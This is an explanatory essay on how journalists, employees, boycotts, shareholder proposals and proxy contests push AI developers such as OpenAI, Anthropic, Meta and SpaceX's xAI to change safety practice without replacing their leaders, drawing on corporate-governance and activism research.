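# How outside pressure changes safety practice at AI developers when their leaders stay in place

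## Who controls AI developers, and what counts as a change in safety practice

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Many people who do not run these companies want them to take more care. Journalists investigate them, shareholders file proposals, campaigners write open letters, employees object to launches, customers ask for assurances and public officials open inquiries. Outside pressure is an attempt by people who do not run a company to change what it does without replacing its leaders. A challenger is a person or group applying this pressure, and a concession is a change that meets all or part of a challenger's demand. Employees count as challengers because they do not run the company, even though they work there.

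Replacing managers is different from pressuring them. Shareholders can run their own candidates for the board against management's (a proxy contest), and a board can dismiss a chief executive. Either way, new people make the decisions. Outside pressure has to work on the people already in charge, who may well think the challenger is wrong. When it works, it does so through a channel, which is a route by which pressure becomes a penalty or a reason that managers act on. Threats of removal make the distinction a little less clear. A pension fund that announces it will vote against a director unless the company publishes its test results is applying pressure for as long as the director keeps the seat.

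### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI. On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and the board rehired him the following Tuesday (Eadicicco and Goldman, *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, CNN). Most of the directors who had voted him out soon left the board.

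Eadicicco and Goldman attribute the dismissal to a fear that Altman was moving too fast for safety. The directors' public statement at the time instead cited his lack of candour with them, so the episode is weak evidence about what boards do for safety. It is better evidence about who holds power, because the directors had the formal right to remove Altman but the removal lasted only four days. The employees had no vote, but they prevailed because the board would have had little left to govern if the engineers had walked out. Challengers without votes depend on the same ability to make a decision harmful to the company, although in this case the employees used it to bring a manager back, not to change how he handled risk.

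### Who holds the votes in late 2026

A formal vote is a legal right to vote on company matters, and it usually comes with shares. None of the five developers works like a textbook company, in which shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and fire the chief executive, and a challenger who wins over enough shareholders can take control.

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, meaning that some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg alone holds most of them at Meta. The arrangement is common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from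 Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed it on February 2, 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. Control of xAI therefore means control of SpaceX. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at 85.1% before the company's stock offering, and JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026), citing the amended prospectus of June 3, put it above 82% afterwards. Under the terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Musk elects a majority of the board through his Class B shares alone and the other directors through his majority of the combined vote. Overseers of investment funds wrote a letter of protest, which Fortune (2026) described. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, they pointed out, so he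 would have to vote against himself to lose the job.

Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, splits control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes this arrangement. The seven co-founders own, through a joint company, a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Public investors buy Class A shares and divide the remaining 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors through a separate class of stock, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus.

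The founders' share is by itself a majority of the general vote, so public shareholders normally cannot win even one of those three seats. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect any result, "regardless of how they vote". But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast their share, it follows the split among the Class A votes.

Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares carry no vote except where the law requires one. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights, for instance over when the company can draw financing, but that having these rights does not prove that any supplier has used them as leverage.

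The trust can elect a majority of the board, so it ought to be the body that challengers care about most. It gained this power in steps. Under the original plan, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes, it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The sitting trustees appoint new trustees, so nobody outside the trust votes on who serves. Current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees hold another class of shares, which carries votes on certain limited matters. On that reading,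 the trust can resist the founders only while enough employees refuse to side with them, which gives Anthropic's employees some of the influence that OpenAI's had in 2023.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of OpenAI Group, the business, since the company restructured in October 2025, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Eadicicco and Goldman write that Altman changed the structure to free the company of its nonprofit overseer, but that account does not fit the Foundation's right to appoint and replace directors. This right does not depend on the Foundation's share of the stock, which was 26% when the restructuring closed. Microsoft then held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

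The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), calls the Foundation's say over safety decisions the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan. On paper, the Foundation has more direct power over safety than Anthropic's trust, which acts through its choice of directors.

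The Foundation and the company have largely the same directors, including Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was at first the only Foundation director without a vote on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has joined its board, also without a vote on the company's board. The bank chiefs David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means almost nothing.

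OpenAI's shareholders have a weaker right. They can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, then with the stakes held in October 2025, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of their own votes to dismiss a director against the Foundation's wishes. In June, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing but had not decided on the timing. Unless the terms change, people who buy those shares will be able to vote on dismissing directors but not on choosing them.

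Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations, a legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In its filing, Anthropic describes a duty to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the public purpose and the best interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. These people are the affected parties, who bear the effects of an AI system without controlling the company, whether or not they use the system. Directors must consider them, but affected parties have no vote and little prospect of success in court. Not For Private Gain observes that under OpenAI's first restructuring plan, only shareholders could have acted if the company grossly disregarded its mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can now intervene at OpenAI on the public's behalf because they supervise the charity that controls the company.

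Closed voting structures limit the influence of impatient investors as well as those worried about safety. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, describes Anthropic's structure as a way to insulate the company from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it believes is best for humanity. Whether such insulation favours safety depends on what the insulated people want. It also leaves a challenger with fewer people to persuade. At Meta and SpaceX, a challenger has to persuade the one man who controls each company.

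### Frameworks, system cards and outside evaluation

Challengers often aim their demands at a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The company writes this policy itself and can change it. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A typical framework sets a capability threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and commits the company to certain safeguards before it releases a model that crosses the threshold.

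A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can use it to check whether the company ran the tests that its framework calls for. But the company chooses what to include, so a card with little detail may mean that the company did little testing or only that it reported little of what it did.

In outside evaluation, people who do not work for the developer test its models or examine its safeguards. Some evaluators belong to private organisations and others to government bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. Unless a law gives them access, they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. The pool of experts is also small. Christiano, for example, is both a senior adviser at the Center and a member of OpenAI's safety committee. At the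 Center, he recuses himself from all matters that concern OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### Five rungs of response

A company can respond to pressure by holding a meeting or by changing its product, and it may call both of them action. A ladder of five rungs separates such responses. Eadicicco and Goldman mention lawsuits in which plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's products convinced young people to harm themselves, which OpenAI denies. Suppose that campaigners concerned about such harm ask a developer to make its chatbot safer for users in distress.

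1. Attention: the managers discuss the demand at their weekly meeting.
2. Disclosure: the company publishes how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers in tests.
3. Written policy: the company adopts a rule against releasing any model that fails those tests.
4. Daily practice: engineers test every model, and a launch slips by three weeks because one failed.
5. Outcomes for affected parties: fewer people come to harm after talking to the chatbot.

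A company can stop at any rung or skip some, for example by fixing the product without announcing a policy. Symbolic compliance is a change in statements, policies or offices that leaves day-to-day practice as it was. Outsiders will often struggle to distinguish it from a real change in practice, because disclosures and policies are public while practice happens in private meetings and code. Outcomes are even harder to judge, because they may take years to show and have many causes besides the company's conduct. Anyone who judges the effect of pressure by counting new policies will tend to overestimate it.

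OpenAI's safety committee shows how wide the gap between policy and practice can be. Its authority to halt a release is public, but its powers are apparently defined more fully in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain says it is unclear whether the committee will use those powers effectively. The group thinks implementation may matter more than the legal terms, and it proposed five indicators for the public to watch over the following year.

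### Three tests of cause

Even when a developer really changes its practice, the people who asked for the change may not have caused it. The simplest test is whether the pressure came before the decision to change, which may have been made months before the announcement. A challenger who hears of a planned change can demand it and then claim credit. The test can also miss real influence, when managers expect a campaign and act before it starts.

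In the same week of February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its ethical restrictions or lose a $200 million contract, and Anthropic loosened its core safety policy. Eadicicco and Goldman treat the two events as separate. Anthropic attributed the policy change to competition, saying that if it stopped growing, rivals who cared less about safety could push ahead. The timing is consistent with that explanation but also with Anthropic yielding to the Pentagon, so timing alone doesn't show why the policy changed.

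Comparing a targeted developer with untargeted ones gives a better estimate of a campaign's effect. Suppose that a campaign targets one developer, and its system cards go from covering two of ten risk topics to covering six. If untargeted developers' cards go from two to five over the same period, something else, perhaps a new law or an industry-wide scare, probably accounts for three of the four added topics, and the campaign for about one. This method underestimates the campaign's effect if the other developers improved their cards because they expected to be targeted next. The estimate is also rough because there are so few developers, each under a different form of control.

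Direct evidence of the company's reasons can show why it made a change when timing and comparison cannot. This evidence usually takes the form of internal emails, board minutes or testimony under oath. The best of it was written at the time by the people who made the decision, for colleagues rather than the public. A written agreement can also be direct evidence. For example, the memoranda recording OpenAI's 20 concessions to the two attorneys general link each one to the officials who required it.

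Public explanations from the company are much weaker evidence. Managers who gave in to pressure have reason to deny it, since an admission encourages the next challenger and may help a plaintiff in court. They also have reason to credit critics for a change they would have made anyway, because it makes them look responsive and may earn goodwill with a regulator. OpenAI describes its negotiation with the attorneys general as nearly a year of "constructive dialogue", while Not For Private Gain writes that the officials "extracted" the concessions. Challengers' accounts should be discounted equally, because challengers need victories to show their supporters. An explanation deserves more weight when it goes against the interests of the person giving it, as when an executive who would be legally liable for a false statement tells investors that public criticism has driven customers away.

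## Why managers who keep their jobs give way

Managers sometimes give way to people who cannot dismiss them, outvote them or take them to court. In *Private Politics*, the economist David Baron (2003) introduced that term for conflicts between activists and firms that the two sides settle without relying on lawmaking or the courts. These conflicts are political because each side tries to impose its will on the other. The activist and the firm compete for the public's support, consumers decide whether to join a boycott, and the two sides bargain over a settlement to end it, which has to hold without a court to enforce it.

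*Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003), an article on how companies and activists fight, opens with a Greenpeace campaign from the summer of 2000. The environmental group wanted Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Sydney Olympics, to stop using hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, in its drinks machines. Greenpeace called a boycott instead of lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban. It also published a poster showing Coca-Cola's advertising polar bears on a melting ice cap, and urged people to paste it on the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Olympics in Athens. The article was written before that deadline, so it shows that Coca-Cola made the promise but not whether it changed the machines.

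### The manager's sum

A manager who cares only about the company's losses should concede when

p × D > C + F

Here p is how much the concession lowers the chance of damage, D is the size of the damage, C is the cost of the concession, and F is the cost of the further demands it prompts.

The same campaign can win a disclosure and have no effect on a launch date, because the two concessions differ in cost. Suppose a campaign would do an AI developer $200 million of damage if it caught on, and the managers think that conceding would cut the chance of this from 30% to 10%. The concession is then worth 20% of $200 million, or $40 million. If the campaigners want the company to disclose its test results, at a cost of $15 million, the managers should agree as long as they expect further demands to cost less than $25 million. If the campaigners want a delay to a product launch that would cost $500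 million, the managers should refuse, even if they expected no further demands. The delay would pay only if the potential damage exceeded $2.5 billion.

Challengers can try to change each of these numbers. They can raise D by picking a company whose customers can easily buy elsewhere. They can raise p by convincing the company that they will stop once it agrees, since a concession gains the company nothing if the campaign continues anyway. They can also lower C by helping with the work. In 1990, when McDonald's was under attack over its packaging, the group Environmental Defense proposed talks. The two set up a joint task force, which studied the company's operations and in 1991 identified 40 steps to cut solid waste by 80%.

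F is harder to control, as British Petroleum (BP) found. In 1997 its chief executive accepted that climate change called for action, and the company set a target of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 10%. Greenpeace praised it. When BP then sought to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska, activists held it to its new image. A Greenpeace campaigner told the Wall Street Journal that BP's green brand had given the group impetus to push for more. In November 2002 BP left the lobby group campaigning to open the refuge to drilling.

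When the threat is weak, a company can refuse outright. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson demanded that the brewer Anheuser-Busch place 15% of its bank deposits, wholesale business and purchases with black-owned firms, and threatened a national boycott. But the company already had minority programmes and good relations with black leaders in St. Louis, its home city, where Jackson's organisation had annoyed many people. The company fought back in the press. After meeting its chairman in 1983, Jackson blamed his earlier criticism on a failure of communication.

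This calculation is simpler than a real decision. Managers have to guess at p and D, and a week of bad headlines may change their guesses more than the facts do. The calculation also treats the company as one person, although some consequences, such as embarrassment in front of colleagues, fall on managers and others fall on shareholders. Finally, the disputed practice can injure thousands of people without changing either side of the inequality, until somebody finds a way to penalize the company for it.

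Most importantly, this calculation leaves out what managers themselves believe. A chief executive who privately agrees with the campaigners may concede even when the calculation favours refusing, and may even welcome the demand as a way to persuade reluctant colleagues. One who believes that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, roughly the reason Anthropic gave for loosening its policy in February 2026, will see the concession as harmful in itself and hold out longer.

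Managers can still act against their convictions when holding to them costs the company enough. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in deep water. Greenpeace activists occupied it for three weeks in front of television cameras. Shell Germany's chairman told Greenpeace that studies favoured disposal at sea. But German motorists boycotted Shell's filling stations, where sales fell by 20 to 30% in June, and Shell abandoned the plan that month. An article in Nature then concluded that sinking the platform would probably have done minimal environmental harm. Greenpeace apologised for its estimate that 5,000 tons of oil sludge were left on board, compared with Shell's estimate of 100 tons. Pressure strong enough to override managers' judgement will do so even when that judgement is sound.

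### Why coverage matters more than lost sales

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, the sociologist Brayden King (2008) studied corporate boycotts reported in major US newspapers between 1990 and 2005 and found that about a quarter ended in a concession. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. King had predicted that a recent fall in sales would also strengthen the effect of coverage, but he reports this strengthening only for reputation. In terms of the inequality, managers whose company already has a bad reputation probably expect the next scandal to do more damage.

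King then asked how boycotts hurt companies. For *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), he and his assistants searched five national newspapers and found 133 boycotts from the same years, aimed at 189 targets, all listed companies. He had enough data to analyse 177 of the targets. For each one, he estimated how the share price would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and compared this with how it actually moved on the day of the announcement and the day after. On average, prices fell short of the estimate by just under half a percent. For a company worth $10 billion, that would be a loss of about $46 million.

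Repeated coverage of a boycott hurt the target's share price more than the announcement did. Each earlier article worsened the price's reaction to a new day of coverage by 0.63 percentage points. After an average amount of earlier coverage, the price rose slightly on a new day of coverage, so only the boycotts that stayed in the news cost investors much. Few stayed in the news. In the six months after the announcement, the newspapers published an average of 0.6 further articles about each target, and never more than six. Boycotts by large organisations received about ten times as much further coverage as those by informal groups, and a celebrity's support roughly quadrupled that coverage.

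Lost sales explain little of the damage boycotts do. The typical boycott hardly affects revenue, King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* in 2017. People who denounce a company often keep buying from it out of habit, and many boycotters, such as the animal rights activists who boycott KFC, bought little or nothing from the company in the first place. The Brent Spar boycott was an exception, because drivers were angry and could fill up elsewhere at no extra cost.

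Media coverage, by contrast, reaches people the company depends on. It can lower employees' morale, deter recruits and attract public authorities, who are less lenient towards firms with damaged reputations, according to Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*. A small group can therefore do as much harm as a large one if reporters cover it. King and a colleague had earlier analysed 342 protests covered by the New York Times. According to BYU News' *BYU study*, the target's share price fell by 0.1% for every paragraph the newspaper printed, and the size of the protest made no difference.

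These studies do not prove that coverage causes concessions. A serious grievance attracts reporters, and it might also shame managers into conceding even without coverage. Coverage may also lose its effect. By 2017, so many boycotts had been announced in such a short time that King thought companies might do better to "wait it out".

The share-price evidence also applies imperfectly to AI developers. Most chief executives can lose their jobs if the share price falls, but Zuckerberg and Musk hold enough votes to lose only money. Coverage is more likely to influence them through its effect on staff, recruits and officials.

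### How defensive gestures can open a company up

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, asked whether repeated challenges, besides winning individual concessions, change how a company treats the next challenger. They randomly chose 300 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, and counted the boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues that each faced from 1993 to 2009. Of the 210 boycotts, 22.4% ended in a concession, close to the 25% in King's earlier sample. Neither tactic removes a manager. Shareholder proposals are almost never binding, and only four of the 1,181 submitted to 250 large companies between 2006 and 2014 won a majority.

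Companies that faced more challenges in one year were more likely the next year to publish their first social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject. By the study's estimates, each extra challenge raised the odds of a first report by about 16% and of a committee by about 26%. The figure for reports is shaky because it would narrowly miss the usual two-sided test of significance. McDonnell and colleagues regard both steps as defensive. A report reassures investors who have started to see the company as risky, and a committee helps it deal with angry outsiders before they damage its reputation.

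To see what followed, the researchers compared 121 cases in which a company took one of these steps with 121 similar companies that did not. They measured receptivity by how a company responded to shareholder proposals on social issues. They counted a response as positive if the company agreed to the proposal and its sponsor withdrew it, neutral if the company let it go to a vote, and negative if the company asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, for permission to leave it off the ballot. If P is the number of positive responses, N the number of negative ones and V the number of proposals, the company's score is (P² − PN)/V² when P is larger than N, (PN − N²)/V² when N is larger, and zero when they are equal. A company that receives four proposals, agrees to three and contests one scores (9 − 3)/16, or 0.375, and a company that contests every proposal scores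 −1.

A year after companies adopted a report or committee, their scores had risen by 0.23 points relative to those of the matched companies, and the gap was still 0.21 points after four years. More than half of the first-year gap arose because the matched companies' scores fell by about 0.15, while the adopters' rose by less than 0.1. The committees and reports may have done more to keep companies from becoming less open than to make them more open.

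Reports and committees both help challengers. Outsiders can use the details in a report to catch the company out, and they can blame the directors on a committee for a scandal. A social responsibility report can run to 300 pages, and companies often hire former activists to write it, King explains in Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015). These employees then argue for the cause from inside the company.

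The researchers use Nike as an example. For decades it answered complaints about sweatshops by pointing out that it did not own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities that had contracts with the company, it adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1999, and it audited factories over 600 times in the next five years. In 2001 it set up a board committee and published its first report. The researchers judge that it has since become one of the most receptive companies in its industry.

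This is the most direct evidence that outside pressure can get managers' attention without replacing them, but the study does not track changes of chief executive. Some of the 300 companies must have changed chief executive, and a new one might both set up a committee and listen more. This is less of a problem for the one-year result than for the four-year result.

The study also provides little evidence about conduct. A company scores well by agreeing to a proposal, whether or not it does what it agreed to do. McDonnell and colleagues checked whether independent ratings of the companies' social performance rose after they adopted a report or committee, and found no significant change. The check was meant to rule out that the companies had become more responsible in general, which would have explained their receptivity. But the same result means that the companies' conduct did not measurably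 improve. On the five-rung ladder, the evidence covers attention, disclosure and written promises.

### Symbolic compliance

Symbolic compliance depends on what organisation researchers call decoupling, a gap between a company's formal policies and its daily work.

In *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), Weaver, Treviño and Cochran distinguished corporate ethics programmes that are part of how a company runs, such as a rule that ties promotion to ethical conduct, from those it can easily keep separate, such as a code of conduct that employees sign and forget. Survey and archival data generally supported their prediction that outside pressure encourages the separable kind, while commitment from top management encourages both. Their companion paper, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), similarly found that forces outside the company had more influence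 on how much a programme covered, while management's commitment had more influence on whether it relied on rules and discipline or on shared values. *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s*, their study of the 1,000 largest US companies, concluded that the vast majority had chosen the cheaper and possibly more symbolic kinds of ethics activity.

The manager's calculation helps to explain this pattern, since symbolic compliance pays when challengers can see policies but not practice. In the invented example, disclosing the test results costs $15 million and avoids $40 million of expected damage, a gain of $25 million before any further demands. Suppose the company could instead publish a statement of principles for $2 million, and that this would calm enough critics to cut the chance of damage by 15 points. The statement would avoid $30 million of expected damage, for a gain of $28 million,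 which is more than the gain from disclosure. If outsiders could check what the company did, and the statement therefore cut the chance by only 5 points, its gain would fall to $8 million, far less than the gain from disclosure.

Ignoring a policy is only one form of decoupling. *Green or greenwashed?* (Knight, 2020), a dissertation on environmental reporting, also lists selective reporting and means-end decoupling. In selective reporting, a company publishes only favourable results. In means-end decoupling, a company follows its policy, but what it does fails to serve the policy's purpose. An AI developer could do this by running every test its safety framework requires when those tests could not detect the danger.

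Not every company responds to pressure with symbolic measures. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) did a field study of this variation in 17 firms, matched by industry and region, that differed in how far they put their social responsibility policies into practice. If similar firms under similar pressure behave differently, something inside them must matter as well. Weaver and colleagues' work suggests that one such factor is top managers' commitment, which outside pressure leaves unchanged if the managers keep their jobs.

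McDonnell and colleagues think that even a symbolic step can have real consequences years later, because it gives later activists a way to influence the company. This is compatible with the ethics research, partly because Weaver and colleagues measured how closely a programme was tied to a company's work, while McDonnell and colleagues measured how the company answered its shareholders. Pressure might well produce a symbolic committee that is later filled by people who take its job seriously. The 2015 study makes this plausible, but its flat performance ratings give no sign that this usually happens.

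### Which companies activists choose

Activists choose their targets deliberately, and Baron advises them to look for a simple, morally clear issue and a company that sells to consumers who can easily switch. If they choose companies that are likely to yield, their success rate will overstate what pressure can do at other companies. Suppose 20 companies out of 100 would give way to a campaign, and activists target 40, including those 20. Half of their campaigns would succeed, although a campaign against a company picked at random would succeed only one time in five.

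Samples drawn from newspapers add to the problem, because they leave out every boycott that reporters ignored. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people mainly remember the ones that worked. In his 2011 study, King tested for part of the bias by estimating which of the 500 largest companies activists were likely to boycott and adjusting his results. The results barely changed, but they concerned share prices and coverage, not concessions.

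McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), however, argue in *Taking Aim* that activists target both the most receptive companies and the most resistant ones, and leave those in between alone. The averages in the 2015 study fit this pattern, with resistant companies receiving 1.46 social proposals a year, receptive companies 0.63 and neutral companies 0.30. The resistant companies were also larger and more often in the news, which may be why activists noticed them. But the receptive companies received about twice as many proposals as the neutral ones, so managers have some reason to worry that a concession will invite more demands.

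Counting only open conflicts can also make pressure look weaker than it is. Baron compares private politics to the US president's veto. Presidents veto few bills, but Congress writes many others with the veto in mind, so the number of vetoes understates the president's influence. Many firms likewise change their policies early to avoid being targeted by activists, and lists of boycotts leave those changes out.

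## Shareholders with votes

Unlike boycotters, shareholders can put a request to a vote at the company's annual meeting through a shareholder proposal, or try to replace directors through a proxy contest. A proposal rarely binds managers even if it passes. Directors can lose their seats in a proxy contest, and research on ordinary companies suggests that the prospect of one is enough to change what managers do. Both are much less of a threat to the founders who control the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX.

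### From filing to the board's answer

A shareholder begins by sending the company a short proposal, often a request for a report. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the company to print the proposal in its proxy materials, the documents it sends to shareholders before a meeting, unless one of the rule's exceptions applies. To exclude a proposal, companies most often argue that it concerns their ordinary business, that they have already done most of what the shareholder requested, or that the shareholder broke a procedural requirement such as a deadline or word limit. These are the leading arguments in *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), a review by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that handles exclusions for companies.

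While the company decides whether to contest a proposal, it often negotiates with the shareholder who filed it. If the company offers enough, the shareholder withdraws the proposal and nobody votes. An older study of TIAA-CREF, a large American pension manager, found that the fund reached agreement with 95% of the companies it approached, and in over 70% of cases it did so without a vote. Published vote counts therefore leave out many of the concessions that shareholders win through proposals.

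Of the 640 proposals that Gibson Dunn counted in the 2026 season, companies excluded 166, filers withdrew 46 and 388 went to a vote. Withdrawals fell from 13% of proposals in 2025 to 7%, though some companies negotiated deals that never appeared in the records. The proposals that reached a vote won 23.8% support on average, and 29 won a majority. Nearly all of those 29 concerned corporate governance, such as how shareholders elect directors, and none were environmental.

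After the vote, the board can do all, part or none of what the proposal asked. It can also use a poor result to keep the subject off later ballots. In 2026 Amazon excluded a proposal about the risks of providing AI services to Israel and the US Department of Homeland Security. Its lawyer argued that similar proposals had come up at earlier meetings and that the 2024 version had won too little support to earn another vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS*.

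### The SEC stops refereeing

Until November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, regards the staff as a fair arbiter in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). In the 2025 season, the staff turned down 31% of the requests they answered.

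On November 17, 2025, the SEC staff stopped judging almost all company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. A company only had to declare that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, and the staff would reply that they did not object. They turned down no requests in the 2026 season. Overall, the share of proposals that companies excluded rose only from 25% to 26%.

Amazon's ballot changed more. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, it tried to exclude seven, and none of those went to a vote. These figures come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which sells voting recommendations to investors. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026)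 reported that five groups, including Oxfam America and the union-aligned SOC Investment Group, had urged shareholders to vote against four Amazon directors over the exclusions.

Filers can also sue companies that leave out their proposals. Six did so in the 2026 season, after about 50 years of few such suits, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Three of the companies settled. AT&T and PepsiCo put the proposals on their ballots, and Axon agreed to publish information on its political spending for five years if the filer stopped submitting proposals on the subject. Courts refused to order Chubb and UnitedHealth to include proposals but ordered BJ's Wholesale Club to include one on deforestation. The pension fund that had sued BJ's later withdrew the proposal. A lawsuit can win a concession, but few small filers can afford one every year.

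In August 2026 SEC staff announced that they would stop answering requests. On September 16 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds its authority and intrudes on state law. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has complained that one man filed about 41% of the proposals voted on in the latest season and that only 8% of his won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. The SEC also objects that filers use the rule to start negotiations and then withdraw their proposals, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains. Challengers value the rule because it lets them negotiate this way. A&O Shearman expects the 2027 season to go ahead before any final decision takes effect.

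If the rule is removed, state law and each company's own documents will determine which proposals shareholders see. Microsoft agreed in September 2026 to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Shareholders at other companies may copy Trillium, an investment firm whose climate proposal BJ's had excluded. Trillium threatened to bring several proposals under the company's bylaws and campaign for them itself, then settled with BJ's. Gibson Dunn sees this as a sign that shareholders are becoming more willing to escalate.

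The SEC's plans would weaken that threat too. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would let a company seek authority to vote other shareholders' proxies on proposals it had left out of its materials, unless those shareholders opted out. The agency also wants to end the notices through which shareholders publish campaign material on its website. In January 2026 it stopped accepting them from anyone with less than $5 million of the company's shares, and by June the number filed had fallen to 64, from 211 a year earlier.

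### Why directors care about a vote that does not bind them

Since 1994 the Council of Institutional Investors has asked its members to withhold their votes from directors who ignore a proposal that won at least half of the votes for and against it. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the main proxy adviser, adopted the same rule a decade later. Directors who ignore a majority vote on a non-binding proposal can therefore face votes against them the next year.

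In *Why Do Shareholder Votes Matter?*, a preliminary draft, Bach and Metzger (2014) studied shareholder proposals from 1997 to 2010 to remove takeover defences. They compared proposals that narrowly won a majority with those that narrowly missed one, assuming that chance largely decides such close votes. When a board ignored a proposal that had won a majority, votes against its directors rose by more than a third the following year. The probability that the chief executive would leave in a way that investors disliked, judging by the share price, rose by more than ten percentage points.

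A majority vote may hurt the directors, but it did not make boards more likely to do what the proposal asked. Many company charters set a higher threshold for approval, for example by counting abstentions as votes against. Passing the official threshold almost tripled the chance that the board would act. This second estimate is less reliable, because Bach and Metzger found signs that managers influence close votes around the official threshold, so chance may not decide which proposals pass it.

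The penalty also depends on a proposal winning a majority, and proposals on AI have not come close. ISS warned that it might oppose directors of companies that refused to put proposals to a vote without a convincing explanation, but it did not recommend voting against any director for that reason in the 2026 season.

### How the threat of a proxy contest works

Since 2022, both sides' candidates for the board in a proxy contest have appeared on one ballot card, so a shareholder can choose some from each. A 2013 estimate put the challenger's average cost at $10.7 million. Most contests end before the vote. In *The Recent Evolution of Shareholder Activism in the United States*, Tonello counted 57 contests in the first ten months of 2025 at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. Only eight reached a vote. Management won five, and the challengers won some of the seats in the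 other three. Many of the remaining 49 contests ended in settlements.

A company may also change before anyone announces a contest. In *The Disciplinary Effects of Proxy Contests*, Fos (2017) studied every US contest from 1994 to 2012. Before a contest, the targets cut investment, built up cash and paid more to shareholders, which he interprets as attempts to change the chance of a contest. They also strengthened their managers' defences against removal. All these companies went on to face a contest, so we cannot tell from them how often such steps succeed. In related work, Fos found that companies with low debt, payouts and market values, which tend to attract contests, often changed their policies without one.

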